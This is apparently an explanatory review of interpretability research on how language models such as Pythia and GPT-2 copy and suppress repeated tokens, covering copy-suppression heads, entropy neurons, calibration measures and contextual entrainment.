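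The models were improving at ordinary prediction during this time. On a fixed sample of text, Pythia-160M's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at the floor and 2.96 at step 3,000. Average loss on ordinary text can easily fall while the error on one kind of sentence grows.

The below-chance result concerns only which of the two names the model prefers. At the lowest-scoring checkpoint, Pythia-160M gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, and its top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

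The dip also appears in other training runs and on other sentences. Nine other versions of Pythia-160M, trained with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all fell below chance, and their lowest points averaged 27.7%. The original model ranked the right name higher on only one of 34 hand-written sentences with more varied grammar.

### Copying heads cause the error

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that made the early models worse. They replaced each head's output in turn and selected the heads whose replacement made the right name more probable and increased its lead over both the repeated name and an unrelated name. In Pythia-160M, 21 of the 144 heads met both criteria.

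They then replaced the outputs of all the selected heads at once, on new prompts, with averages from sentences in which no name repeats. At the floor, this shifted the gap between the two names towards the correct name by 0.80 logits in Pythia-160M, 0.29 in Pythia-410M and 0.38 in Pythia-1B. They also tested 200 groups of other Pythia-160M heads with similar attention and outputs. Replacing any of these groups improved the gap by at most 0.06 logits, compared with 1.09 for the selected heads on the same prompts.

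Another experiment showed that these heads copy a particular name. Dahiya and Blondin left the sentence unchanged but replaced the heads' value vectors at the first "John" with those from a sentence that had a different name there. In Pythia-160M, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the other name rose by 2.3.

The early model seems to favor the repeated name because its heads have two mentions to copy from, not because it detects the repetition and gives "John" an extra boost. With such a boost, two mentions should raise a name's logit by more than the sum of their separate effects. In Pythia-160M, they raised it by about 1.05 logits less than that sum, and the other models also showed a shortfall.

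### The suppressing head develops later

In the ablation test described earlier, L8H9 was the main suppressing head in the final version of Pythia-160M. Dahiya and Blondin traced this head back through the checkpoints. The attention values in the table are measured from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the repeated name. The direct effect is the projection of the head's output onto that name's unembedding direction, so a negative value means that the head lowers the name's logit.

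| Training step | Loss on ordinary text | Attention | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.73 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (floor) | 3.14 | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 2.96 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 2.80 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (final) | – | 0.934 | −6.220 |

L8H9 was almost inactive when the model was most often wrong. A thousand steps later, its attention was close to its final value, but its direct effect was only about a fifth of its final size. L12H12, the equivalent head in Pythia-410M, showed a similar delay. This suggests that these heads learned where to attend before they finished learning what to write, though changes in the unembedding vectors during training could also contribute. For Pythia-1B, figures are available only for the checkpoint where the model was most often wrong and for the end of training. Between the two, the attention of L11H0 rose from 0.014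 to 0.527 and its direct effect went from −0.025 to −7.27.

Multiplying L8H9's output by 16 at the floor raised accuracy only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the early head was not simply a weaker version of the final one.

Tracing heads backwards from the final model would miss any suppressing head that faded during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) shows that induction heads can fade this way. In three models with around a billion parameters, the induction circuit's original heads overlapped by only about a third with its final ones. One of the strongest early heads in OLMoE fell from 165 on the study's measure of induction to 3 by the end of training. If Pythia had a suppressing head at the floor that later faded, though, it was too weak to keep the wrong name from ranking above the right one.

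### Moving a trained head into an early model

If the early models fail partly because they lack suppression, a trained suppressing head should improve them. Dahiya and Blondin tested this with a parameter transplant:

1. They took the suppressing head's query, key, value and output matrices from the final checkpoint, along with the biases that belong to that head alone.
2. They put these into the same head at the floor and left every other weight unchanged.
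3. They ran the early model normally, so the transplanted head computed its attention and output from the early model's own residual stream.

They scored the result by how much of the improvement between the floor and the end of training it recovered. In Pythia-160M, the right name's logit minus the repeated name's was −0.753 at the floor, 0.849 with the transplant and 3.790 at the end. The share recovered is therefore

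(0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 35.3%

The table gives the results for all three models, with the gaps in logits.

| Model | Gap at the floor | Gap with transplant | Final gap | Share recovered | Accuracy with transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

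One head was enough to make each early model favor the right name on average, so the early residual stream must already contain most of the information a trained head uses to locate the repeated name and make it less likely.

As a control, Dahiya and Blondin transplanted eight randomly chosen heads at once, which recovered between −4.7% and 10.7% of the improvement, so adding trained weights doesn't help in general. But they excluded from the draw the twenty heads that most strongly promote the right name, and some of those would probably have helped. In Pythia-410M, transplanting eight such heads along with the suppressing head raised the share recovered to 88.1%.

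Other heads matter in the final model as well. Ablating L8H9 reduced the gap from 3.79 to 1.13 logits, but the model still gave the right name the higher logit on 78% of prompts.

### L8H9 lowers the wrong name

In GPT-2 Small, L8H9 helps the model answer correctly by making it less likely to predict "John", the repeated name and the wrong answer. L10H7 has the opposite effect, because it makes the model less likely to predict "Mary", the right answer.

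Both heads could still be copy suppressors, because the definition requires only that a head lower a token that earlier layers predict. Tigges and colleagues noticed the same difference between Pythia and GPT-2. They suggested that in Pythia, earlier layers already predict both names strongly, so the suppressing heads lower the name that appears more often. In GPT-2 Small, the name movers strongly favour "Mary" before L10H7 acts.

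Part of this difference may come from how researchers chose the heads. When analyzing how the circuit works, Tigges and colleagues kept only heads whose ablation weakened the preference for the right name, and Dahiya and Blondin chose the head whose ablation weakened it most. Both methods exclude heads like L10H7. Pythia has such heads too, since the standing suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured reduces the right name's lead. The results from Gupta and colleagues therefore concern different heads from L8H9, though both studies call them suppressing heads.

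### Does a prediction trigger L8H9?

*Copying Before Suppression* shows that L8H9 suppresses a repeated name, but does not show that it does so because earlier layers predict that name, which copy suppression also requires.

The closest experiment replaced the output of the model's first perceptron with its output on a sentence without a repeated name. In the final Pythia-160M, this reduced L8H9's attention to the second "John" from 0.93 to 0.68. Almost none of the effect reached L8H9 directly from the perceptron, so other components must carry the information. These could be copying heads, since 12 of the 21 that Dahiya and Blondin identified are in layers before L8H9. They could also be heads that detect repetition without predicting anything.

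L8H9's attention pattern gives some support to the second explanation. If the head attended to any mention of a predicted name, we might expect it to divide its attention between the two mentions of "John", but it places 93% on the second. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small, which steer the name movers' attention, also attend to the second "John" and use information that the name is a repeat. L8H9 directly suppresses "John", but the ablation doesn't show how much of its total effect comes through later heads.

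A better test would remove the copying heads' output from L8H9's query and measure whether its attention to "John" falls. McDougall and colleagues ran the equivalent test on L10H7 and found that most of its bias toward "Mary" disappeared. Until someone runs this test in Pythia, it will be unclear whether L8H9's suppression is copy suppression.

### How far the pattern extends

The larger Pythia models, with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, also fell below chance early in training, to 29.7%, 32.3% and 42.0%. Dahiya and Blondin showed that disrupting information about the repeated name in these models helps early in training and hurts at the end, but they did not trace a suppressing head.

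They traced a suppressing head through training in each of two versions of GPT-2 Small that Stanford researchers had trained separately. At step 1,500, both models gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and ablating the head that would later become suppressing changed the gap between the two logits by only about 0.002. By the end of training, ablating it reduced the gap by 1.93 logits in one model and 1.51 in the other. The heads were L10H10 and L10H7. McDougall also studied a head labeled L10H7, but the match is a coincidence, because head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models.

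The evidence from OLMo-1B was weaker. Its accuracy was 43.7% at an early checkpoint, and disrupting the state at the second mention improved the gap by only 0.04 logits. The same disruption reduced the gap by 5.14 logits at the end of training. This shows only that the state's role changed, because Dahiya and Blondin didn't study individual heads in OLMo.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On a test of factual recall with a competing answer in the prompt, accuracy fell to 8.3% at step 3,000 and later reached 91.7%. A head that suppresses the competing answer in the final model had almost no effect during the dip. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement showed no such reversal. The full sequence, in which identified copying heads hurt performance before a suppressing head develops, is therefore established only for the names task in three fairly small Pythia models.

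### Three theories of why suppressing heads form

McDougall and colleagues offered three explanations, which they called speculative, for why heads like L10H7 form. They also warned that a head's main use in a trained model may not be the reason it formed.

**Curbing overconfidence.** Raising a favoured token's logit reduces the loss by less and less if the token is correct, but keeps increasing the loss if it is wrong. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the model increases the favourite's lead from 4 logits to 5. The loss falls by 0.011 if the favourite is correct and rises by 0.989 if it is wrong, so the increase lowers the expected loss only if the favourite is wrong less than about 1.1% of the time. Training could produce suppressing heads because they limit such leads.

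L10H7 reduces overconfidence in GPT-2 Small, but McDougall and colleagues note that this could be a side effect. The Pythia results are weak evidence against the theory. The repeated name had an average probability of only 2.4% shortly before L8H9 began to suppress it, but the head learned from all of the training text, and the model may have been far more confident about copied words elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues proposed checking whether the wrong prediction was already very confident in the text where a newly forming head reduces the loss most, but neither checkpoint study did this.

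Most words become more likely once they have appeared, so heads in early layers may learn to copy them with little regard for context. Heads in later layers could then learn to suppress copying when it is wrong, as in "All's fair in love and love". If so, suppression should develop along with copying or after it.

The checkpoints mostly support that order. In a separately trained Pythia-160M with more frequent checkpoints, Dahiya and Blondin found that the copying heads were clearly harmful from step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads clearly helped only from step 6,000. But the order alone doesn't prove that copying caused suppression to develop. Both could depend on something else in training, or suppression might take longer to learn.

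A much simpler experiment shows how the order could arise. Dahiya and Blondin trained ten small transformers on sequences of three symbols. Usually the symbols were all different and the answer was the last one. In 2% to 10% of sequences, depending on the run, the last symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one. All ten networks fell below chance accuracy on these exceptions for part of training. A common copying rule with rare exceptions is enough to produce such a dip, although the experiment doesn't show that the networks developed suppressing heads.

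This theory overlaps with the overconfidence theory, because naive copying may cause the overconfidence. The two theories differ when a copied prediction is usually wrong but not very confident. Correcting it would still reduce the loss, but the argument about diminishing returns wouldn't apply.

**Offsetting tied embeddings.** GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix. If a token's vector e passes through the network unchanged, it adds e · e = |e|² to that token's own logit. This is always positive, so the model starts out tending to predict that the current token will immediately repeat. Suppressing heads might form to cancel this tendency.

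The strongest suppressing heads that McDougall and colleagues found were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's versions of GPT-2, all of which have tied embeddings. Suppressing heads also appear in models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, including Pythia, so tying can't be the general explanation, though it might make the heads stronger. To test this, McDougall and colleagues suggested checking whether a suppressing head in a tied model attends mostly to the current token early in training.

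L10H7 mostly does not suppress function words, but this fits all three theories, so it doesn't help decide between them. Earlier layers probably do little to copy function words and may predict them less confidently. These words also have short unembedding vectors, which make |e|² small.

Dropout might also encourage suppression, because a suppressing head could make the output steadier by subtracting less whenever dropout removed a copying head. However, McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. As with tied embeddings, it could still affect how strong the suppressing heads become.

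The evidence fits the naive-copying theory best, mainly because copying appears before suppression in the models researchers have checked. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change how much a model copies during training and measure how suppression changes.

### Training a model with less reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, made a change of this kind, though they wanted to know whether models need induction heads to learn other tasks from examples in a prompt. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with a method they call Hapax, which leaves a prediction out of the loss if the correct token completes a pair of tokens that has already appeared. If A B appears twice in a text, for example, the second B doesn't count. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

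At the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy on repeated strings of random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. At step 5,000, the ordinary model scored 93.7% and the Hapax model scored 13.3%. A model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from doesn't explain the difference.

If suppressing heads form to correct naive copying, a model that copies less should have fewer of them. Şahin and colleagues partially measured suppression. In each model, they took the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token due to repeat and measured each head's effect on that token's logit. Six of the ten lowered it in the Hapax model, compared with two in the ordinary model.

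This is weaker evidence against the naive-copying theory than it looks, because the Hapax method also rewards the model for avoiding repeats. Suppose B followed A earlier in the text, and when A recurs, the next token is B 70% of the time and C the rest of the time. An ordinary model does best by giving B a probability of 70%. Under Hapax, only the cases where C comes next count towards the loss, so the model does best by giving B zero probability. Training therefore encourages suppression directly, whether or not the model has learned to copy. Consistent with this, the Hapax model became worse at repeating passages of natural text as training went on.

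The comparison is also limited because only one head in the Hapax model reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Its ten highest-scoring heads therefore attend to the repeating token much less strongly as a group. Şahin and colleagues also didn't test whether the six suppressing heads respond to the model's predictions. Some may simply match the earlier A and suppress whatever followed it, which would make them anti-induction heads but not copy suppressors.

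A fairer version could also leave out the predictions where copying B would be wrong, so that training neither encourages nor discourages copying after a repeated A. Another experiment could delay copying without penalising it. Şahin and colleagues report that Wang and Murfet (2026) made induction heads form sooner, later or not at all in a three-million-parameter model by giving some tokens more or less weight in training. If delaying copying also delayed suppression, that would support the naive-copying theory much more strongly than the order seen in Pythia does. Training otherwise identical models with and without tied embeddings would show whether tying makes suppression stronger.

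## Measurements of confidence and calibration

Attention heads that suppress copied tokens reduce the loss only if the model would otherwise give those tokens too high a probability on average. Researchers can check this in a trained model by measuring its calibration, whatever caused the heads to form.

### When lowering a copied token helps

Suppose a model often gives a copied token a probability of 0.6, but the token is correct only 30% of the time. Treat the rest of the vocabulary as a single alternative with a probability of 0.4. The expected loss, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

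−0.3 ln 0.6 − 0.7 ln 0.4 = 0.795

Lowering the token's logit by 1.25 multiplies its odds by e^(−1.25), or about 0.29. The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.43, which is a probability of 0.30, and the expected loss becomes

−0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.611

The saving of 0.184 nats would be the same with thousands of alternatives, because lowering one logit doesn't change the ratios between the others.

More generally, let p be the probability the model gives a token and q the share of the time the token is correct. The expected loss L changes with the token's logit z at the rate

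dL/dz = p − q

Training therefore pushes a logit down wherever p is greater than q, and stops when they are equal. In the example, lowering the logit by 1.25 minimizes the expected loss. Lowering it by about 2.75 would cancel the benefit, and lowering it further would make the loss higher than it was originally. If the copied token had been correct 60% of the time, as the model predicted, lowering its logit by 1.25 would have raised the expected loss from 0.67 to 0.86.

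A correction can also reduce the average loss while making most predictions worse. If a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a token that is correct 90% of the time, reducing that probability to 0.90 raises the loss by 0.05 nats in the nine cases out of ten where the token is correct and lowers it by 0.69 nats in the tenth. The average loss falls from 0.346 to 0.325 nats. How often a head lowers the loss is therefore a poor measure of whether it improves calibration.

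### Entropy and overconfidence in GPT-2 Small's heads

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token has the same share. McDougall and colleagues computed the entropy of GPT-2 Small's output before and after subtracting one head's output from the final residual stream. The difference is the head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, as expected of components that narrow down the next token. L10H7 raises it and stands out the most of any head. L11H10, the other negative head from the names task, and L8H10 also raise it noticeably.

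Entropy does not depend on which token was correct, so a head could raise it by making good predictions worse. Suppressing a favoured token also does not always raise entropy. In the example above, with only one alternative, reducing the copied token's probability from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.61. If ten equally likely alternatives share the remaining probability, the same reduction raises the entropy from 1.59 to 2.22. L10H7 probably raises entropy because real text usually has many alternatives.

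The overconfidence test does use the correct answers. It works as follows:

1. Group the model's predictions by the probability it gave them, and find how often the predictions in each group were correct. Plotting one against the other gives a calibration curve.
2. Subtract the curve of a perfectly calibrated model, for which the two numbers are always equal. Call the difference d(p).
3. Do the same for a model that only ever makes predictions with complete certainty, and call that difference d*(p).
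4. Measure how far the real model's difference resembles the overconfident one.

The last step is a normalised inner product, which multiplies the two curves point by point and adds up the results:

overconfidence = ∫ d(p) d*(p) dp / ∫ d*(p)² dp

The score is 1 for the perfectly overconfident model and 0 for a perfectly calibrated one. A negative score means the model is underconfident overall. Because the errors keep their signs, overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others, so a score near zero doesn't guarantee good calibration.

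McDougall and colleagues removed the direct effect of one head at a time and measured the change in this score. A head's contribution is that change with the sign reversed. Most heads make GPT-2 Small more overconfident. L10H7 reduces overconfidence, again by a margin that stands out, and L11H10 and L8H10 also reduce it.

One sentence in the paper contradicts this result by stating that removing L10H7's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to "net under-confident". If the head reduces overconfidence, as it does according to the accompanying figure's caption, removing its effect should make the model more overconfident. The preprint by McDougall and colleagues contains the same sentence and caption, so the contradiction predates the published version. The sentence is almost certainly the mistake, because the caption agrees with both the entropy result and the proposal in the discussion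 that follows that negative heads reduce overconfidence.

If L8H10 slightly weakens predictions that are usually correct, as in the example with a probability of 0.95, that would explain how it can help on average while doing harm more often than not. The overall score can't confirm this because it doesn't show which predictions the head changed.

The same limitation applies to L10H7, whose calibration curve combines predictions of words already in the text with predictions of new words, so it doesn't show whether the copied predictions were the overconfident ones. McDougall and colleagues caution that the improvement in calibration may be "merely incidental". They argue that if the heads formed to suppress naive copying, "copy-suppression heads" would be a better name than "calibration heads".

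### Neurons that flatten the whole distribution

If the loss penalises all overconfidence, a model should also have ways to reduce its confidence that don't depend on a particular word. Entropy neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues named in their work on GPT-2, are the clearest example. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work.

These neurons are in the last layer. In GPT-2 they have unusually large output weights, even though training penalises large weights. Projecting those weights onto the vocabulary, however, gives nearly the same value for every token. The neurons lengthen the residual stream in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Before the unembedding, the network divides the stream by a scaling factor that grows with its length, so the added length shrinks the parts that determine the logits.

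GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues measured how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions in it and found that the response drops close to zero at around the 755th. This leaves about a dozen directions that barely affect the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely to these.

In the first toy example, " love", " war" and " peace" had probabilities of 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Dividing every logit by 1.5 changes these to 61%, 31% and 8%. The model becomes less confident, but the order stays the same, as it would after division by any positive number. Subtracting 2 from the logit of " love", as a copy-suppression head might, puts " war" ahead.

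Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism on 25,600 tokens of web text by replacing each neuron's activation with its average, once with the scaling factor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect on the loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. Direct logit attribution could therefore easily miss these neurons.

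Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, though the neurons were clearer in some models than in others. The scaling factor accounted for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Phi-2, and 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Dropout may contribute to the difference. When two versions of Pythia-160M were trained identically except for dropout, the unembedding matrix responded more weakly to its least important directions in the version trained with dropout.

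Neuron 2378 in layer 11 is one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. Capping its activation at the average slightly lowered the loss on predictions that were already correct and sharply raised it on some that were confident and wrong. The neuron therefore increases the loss slightly most of the time but prevents occasional large losses. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B behaves similarly.

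### How entropy neurons respond to repeated text

Stolfo and colleagues then tested the neurons on passages of 100 tokens, each repeated immediately. During the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell because induction heads could predict the next token, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Holding neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first copy lowered the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes predictions on the repeated text much less certain. Results were similar for six-token phrases that recur naturally in web text.

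The neurons didn't all act this way. Holding two of the others at their earlier levels slightly raised the entropy, which suggests they had been making the model a little more confident.

To test whether induction heads drive neuron 2378, the researchers blocked three of them (L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9) by forcing them to attend only to the first token in the text. Blocking L5H1 alone significantly reduced the neuron's activation. Blocking the other two alone made little difference, but blocking them along with L5H1 brought the activation close to its level during the first copy.

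GPT-2 Small therefore has at least two components that restrain copying, L10H7 and neuron 2378, though only L10H7 specifically targets the copied word. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that entropy neurons respond to a signal that induction has taken place, but they may instead respond to high confidence from any source. Blocking the induction heads would remove both the signal and most of the confidence, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

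Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which shift each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. These neurons move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text, which are a reasonable guess when the model has little other information. In Pythia-410M, one of them lowers the model's confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they infer that the model tends to predict common tokens more often than their frequency justifies, so suppressing them brings its output closer to the true frequencies. L10H7, by contrast, largely does not suppress the most common function words.

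These measurements concern confidence more than calibration. Stolfo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no precise definition of confidence and used entropy and distance from token frequencies as rough substitutes.

### Do entropy neurons stop models copying false statements?

The link with induction heads raised the possibility that entropy neurons suppress copying in general. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They grouped the answers by whether they repeated the prompt ("Italy"), came from memory ("France") or did neither. Then they set a few entropy neurons in the last layer (12 of 8,192 in Microsoft's Phi-1.5) to their average activations and counted how many answers changed group.

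One prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Phi-1.5 answered "English" before the ablation and "Japanese" after it. Such changes were rare. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed to match the prompt, with averages for 100 random neuron sets of the same size in brackets.

| Model | From neither answer to the prompt's | From memory to the prompt's |
|---|---|---|
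| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context, but their results support a much weaker claim. In Phi-1.5, ablating these neurons moved only 2.5% of undefined answers and 0.4% of memory-based answers to the answer in the prompt. In GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-3, it moved fewer memory-based answers to the prompt's answer than ablating random neurons did. In Mistral, it shifted memory-based answers but not undefined ones. Across all prompts, the ablation moved between 0.1% and 1.0% of answers from one group to another, depending on the model.

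Some answers also changed in ways unrelated to copying. In Llama-3, removing entropy neurons moved 3.1% of undefined answers to the memorised answer, compared with 0.1% when random neurons were removed. The removal may simply have changed the outcome where several answers were almost tied.

The test is also poorly suited to these neurons because Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most probable token as its answer, and a neuron that only rescales the logits cannot change which token is most probable. The changes they observed must come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits. Measuring the probability of the copied answer before and after the ablation would better test whether the neurons limit copying.

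The results also depended on the replacement value. Setting Llama-3's neurons to their median activations moved 0.1% of answers to a different group, while fixing them near the top of their range moved 99.5%. The second result shows that holding these neurons at an extreme value can disrupt the model, but it provides little evidence about what they do at their usual levels.

### Damping in the final layer

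Copy-suppression heads can only weaken predictions of words already in the text, but models also weaken predictions of other words. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied prompts that name a country but not its capital, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". They combined 15 wordings with 15 countries and used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of the country and the capital through GPT-2 Small. The country appeared first as a prediction, and the capital overtook it in layer 10. Both probabilities then fell sharply towards the end of the network.

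Lv and colleagues traced the fall in the capital's probability to the last layer's attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP). Most of the heads attend to the first position in the text, where some of their OV circuits produce common tokens such as "the" and "and". Adding these to the residual stream dilutes the prediction. The MLP then pushes the stream towards an average of all the token vectors, weighted by token frequency.

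To undo the first effect, Lv and colleagues made the heads attend only to the current position. To undo the second, they estimated the constant part of the perceptron's output and subtracted it. Together, the two changes raised the capital's average probability from 5.5% to 25.9%. Similar interventions worked on other tasks and in other models. Their account of the perceptron is less certain. They call it anecdotal because they could test it only in GPT-2 models, for which they had token frequency data.

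They call this a universal mechanism against overconfidence. It does weaken correct answers, but they didn't show that the answers had been too confident. After "the capital of France is", a writer might continue with "not", "a" or "the" as well as "Paris", and a good prediction has to allow for all of these. When the prompt began with one or two completed examples about other countries, which made it clear that a city name should follow, the final fall was much smaller. This suggests that the last layer adjusts at least partly for other plausible continuations, rather than weakening every confident answer to the same degree.

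The same experiment helps separate this damping from copy suppression. Lv and colleagues replaced the outputs of L10H7 and L11H10 with their averages over prompts about other countries. The fall in the probability of "France" in layer 10 became smaller, while the probability of "Paris" rose only slightly. The two heads therefore mainly suppressed "France", the word in the prompt, and something else caused most of the damping of the answer, "Paris".

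### Smoothing within the copying circuit

Copying heads can also limit their own confidence. Statisticians have long known that raw counts make poor predictions when there are few of them. If a word has appeared twice and the same word followed it both times, counting alone gives that continuation a probability of 100% and every other word zero. The loss is then infinite if anything else comes next. Smoothing avoids this by adding a small amount to every count. If token m has followed the current context N(m) times out of N, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

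P(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + αV)

With five tokens and α = 1, a continuation seen two times out of two gets a probability of 3/7, or 43%. A continuation seen twenty times out of twenty gets 21/25, or 84%. The discount shrinks as evidence accumulates.

*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., ICML 2026) shows how an induction circuit can apply this formula. The head attends to every position where the current context occurred before and to a marker at the start of the text. Each match contributes the token that followed it, and the marker contributes equally to every token. If the marker receives αV times as much attention as a single match, the weighted average of these contributions exactly equals the smoothed probability.

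A second form of smoothing, which doesn't need the marker, occurs when the head's attention is less focused. The head then also gives some weight to partial matches, such as places where only one of the last two tokens is the same. The prediction mixes evidence from longer and shorter contexts, relying more on the shorter ones when exact matches are rare. Statistical language models used a similar method, called Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, decades ago.

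To see whether training produces these solutions, D'Angelo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on artificial sequences with a five-token vocabulary. Each token depended on the previous two, with probabilities that differed between sequences. In one version of the task, adding a constant to each count is optimal, and the trained networks' predictions came close to optimal. In another, contexts that ended in the same token had related probabilities, and the networks predicted better than the same method did with any fixed constant the researchers tried. The attention patterns matched the theory in both versions, although the researchers had set the marker's vector in advance to one that favours no token.

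Smoothing doesn't require attention either. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), earlier work shows that a single layer of Mamba, a sequence model without attention, can apply the formula with α = 1.

These experiments show that a network can learn to copy cautiously without a separate component to suppress copying. That weakens any argument that copying heads must be overconfident and need a later head to correct them. But five-token sequences are far simpler than natural language, where a word's chance of recurring depends on grammar and meaning as well as counts. GPT-2 Small's copying heads remain overconfident enough that L10H7 reduces the loss by correcting them, so any smoothing they do is incomplete.

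This mechanism resembles the damping that Lv and colleagues found. In both, heads attend to the start of the text and add something that doesn't depend on the text's content. In GPT-2 Small they add common tokens, while in the small networks they add every token equally. Nobody has tested whether GPT-2's heads perform a kind of smoothing.

### Telling a calibration head from a copy-suppression head

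The evidence supports a general pressure against overconfidence, and token-specific suppression is one of several responses to it. The pressure follows from the loss, since training pushes down any logit that is too high on average, whatever made it high. L10H7 lowers the logits of particular words already in the text, entropy neurons flatten the whole distribution, and the last layer of GPT-2 shifts probability towards common words. However, only the test on GPT-2 Small's heads measured calibration directly. The other studies of language models measured entropy, the probability of a correct answer or the choice of answer.

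"Calibration head" describes a head's effect on the accuracy of the model's probabilities, while "copy-suppression head" describes what triggers the head and what it writes. L10H7 can fit both descriptions. The useful question is whether it responds to overconfidence in general or only to copying, which is often overconfident.

To find out, a researcher could collect predictions to which the earlier layers give the same probability, say 0.6, and sort them in two ways: by whether the predicted word is already in the text, and by whether predictions of that type are usually too confident. The two kinds of head should then behave differently:

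| Predicted word | Predictions of this type are overconfident | Predictions of this type are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the text | Both kinds of head suppress it | Only a copy-suppression head suppresses it |
| Not in the text | Only a calibration head suppresses it | Neither suppresses it |

The types have to be ones that a model could distinguish using only the text before the next word. For example, copied words might be reliable in a repeated legal clause and unreliable in a news story. Sorting individual predictions by whether they turned out to be right would not be a fair test of a calibration head, because that information isn't available when the prediction is made.

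Existing results fill in part of this table for L10H7. On prompts about capitals, the head has little effect on "Paris", which isn't in the text. It also suppresses copied words where copying is right, as in the names task and in Campregher and colleagues' prompts that stated a true fact. These results and the head's QK and OV circuits suggest that copying triggers the suppression. But the names task and the factual prompts are artificial. A head that learned from ordinary text to suppress copied words because copying is unreliable there could still suppress them in prompts where copying always works.

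A simpler check would be to plot separate calibration curves for words already in the text and for new words, with and without L10H7. If removing the head made the model more overconfident only when predicting words already in the text, the head's contribution to calibration would come from suppressing copies. If removing it made the model more overconfident on both kinds of words, the head would have a more general effect on confidence.

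Researchers could also remove L10H7 and then divide all the model's logits by the single number that minimizes the loss, which would imitate an ideal entropy neuron. If this reversed most of the increase in loss caused by removing the head, the head's main benefit would be lowering the model's confidence in general. If much of the increase remained, the benefit would depend on suppressing the right words.

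## What models do when text repeats

The final logits combine the effect of a copy-suppression head with that of every copying head, and copying usually has the larger effect. Once a token has appeared in the text, most models give it a higher probability than before, even if it has nothing to do with what comes next.

### One mention raises a token's logit

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured this effect for tokens mentioned only once and named it contextual entrainment. They took facts from a dataset called LRE, placed a short context before a question, and compared the model's logits with and without the context. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the four kinds of context looked like this:

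- Related: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- Irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- Random: a single word from a standard collection of English text, such as "Promotion".
- Counterfactual: "On the inside, bananas are green."

None of these contexts gives the answer, "orange", or contradicts it. In all five models, every kind of context raised the logit of the word it introduced, such as "white" or "Promotion". Without the context, these words typically had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and the context could multiply that by 10 to 100.

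The rise was larger when the related statement was false. The table gives the average increase in the introduced word's logit.

| Model | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.04 | 4.93 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.60 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.70 | 4.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.26 | 4.65 |

If the other logits stay the same, raising a word's logit by 3.70 multiplies its odds by about 40, and raising it by 4.72 multiplies them by about 112.

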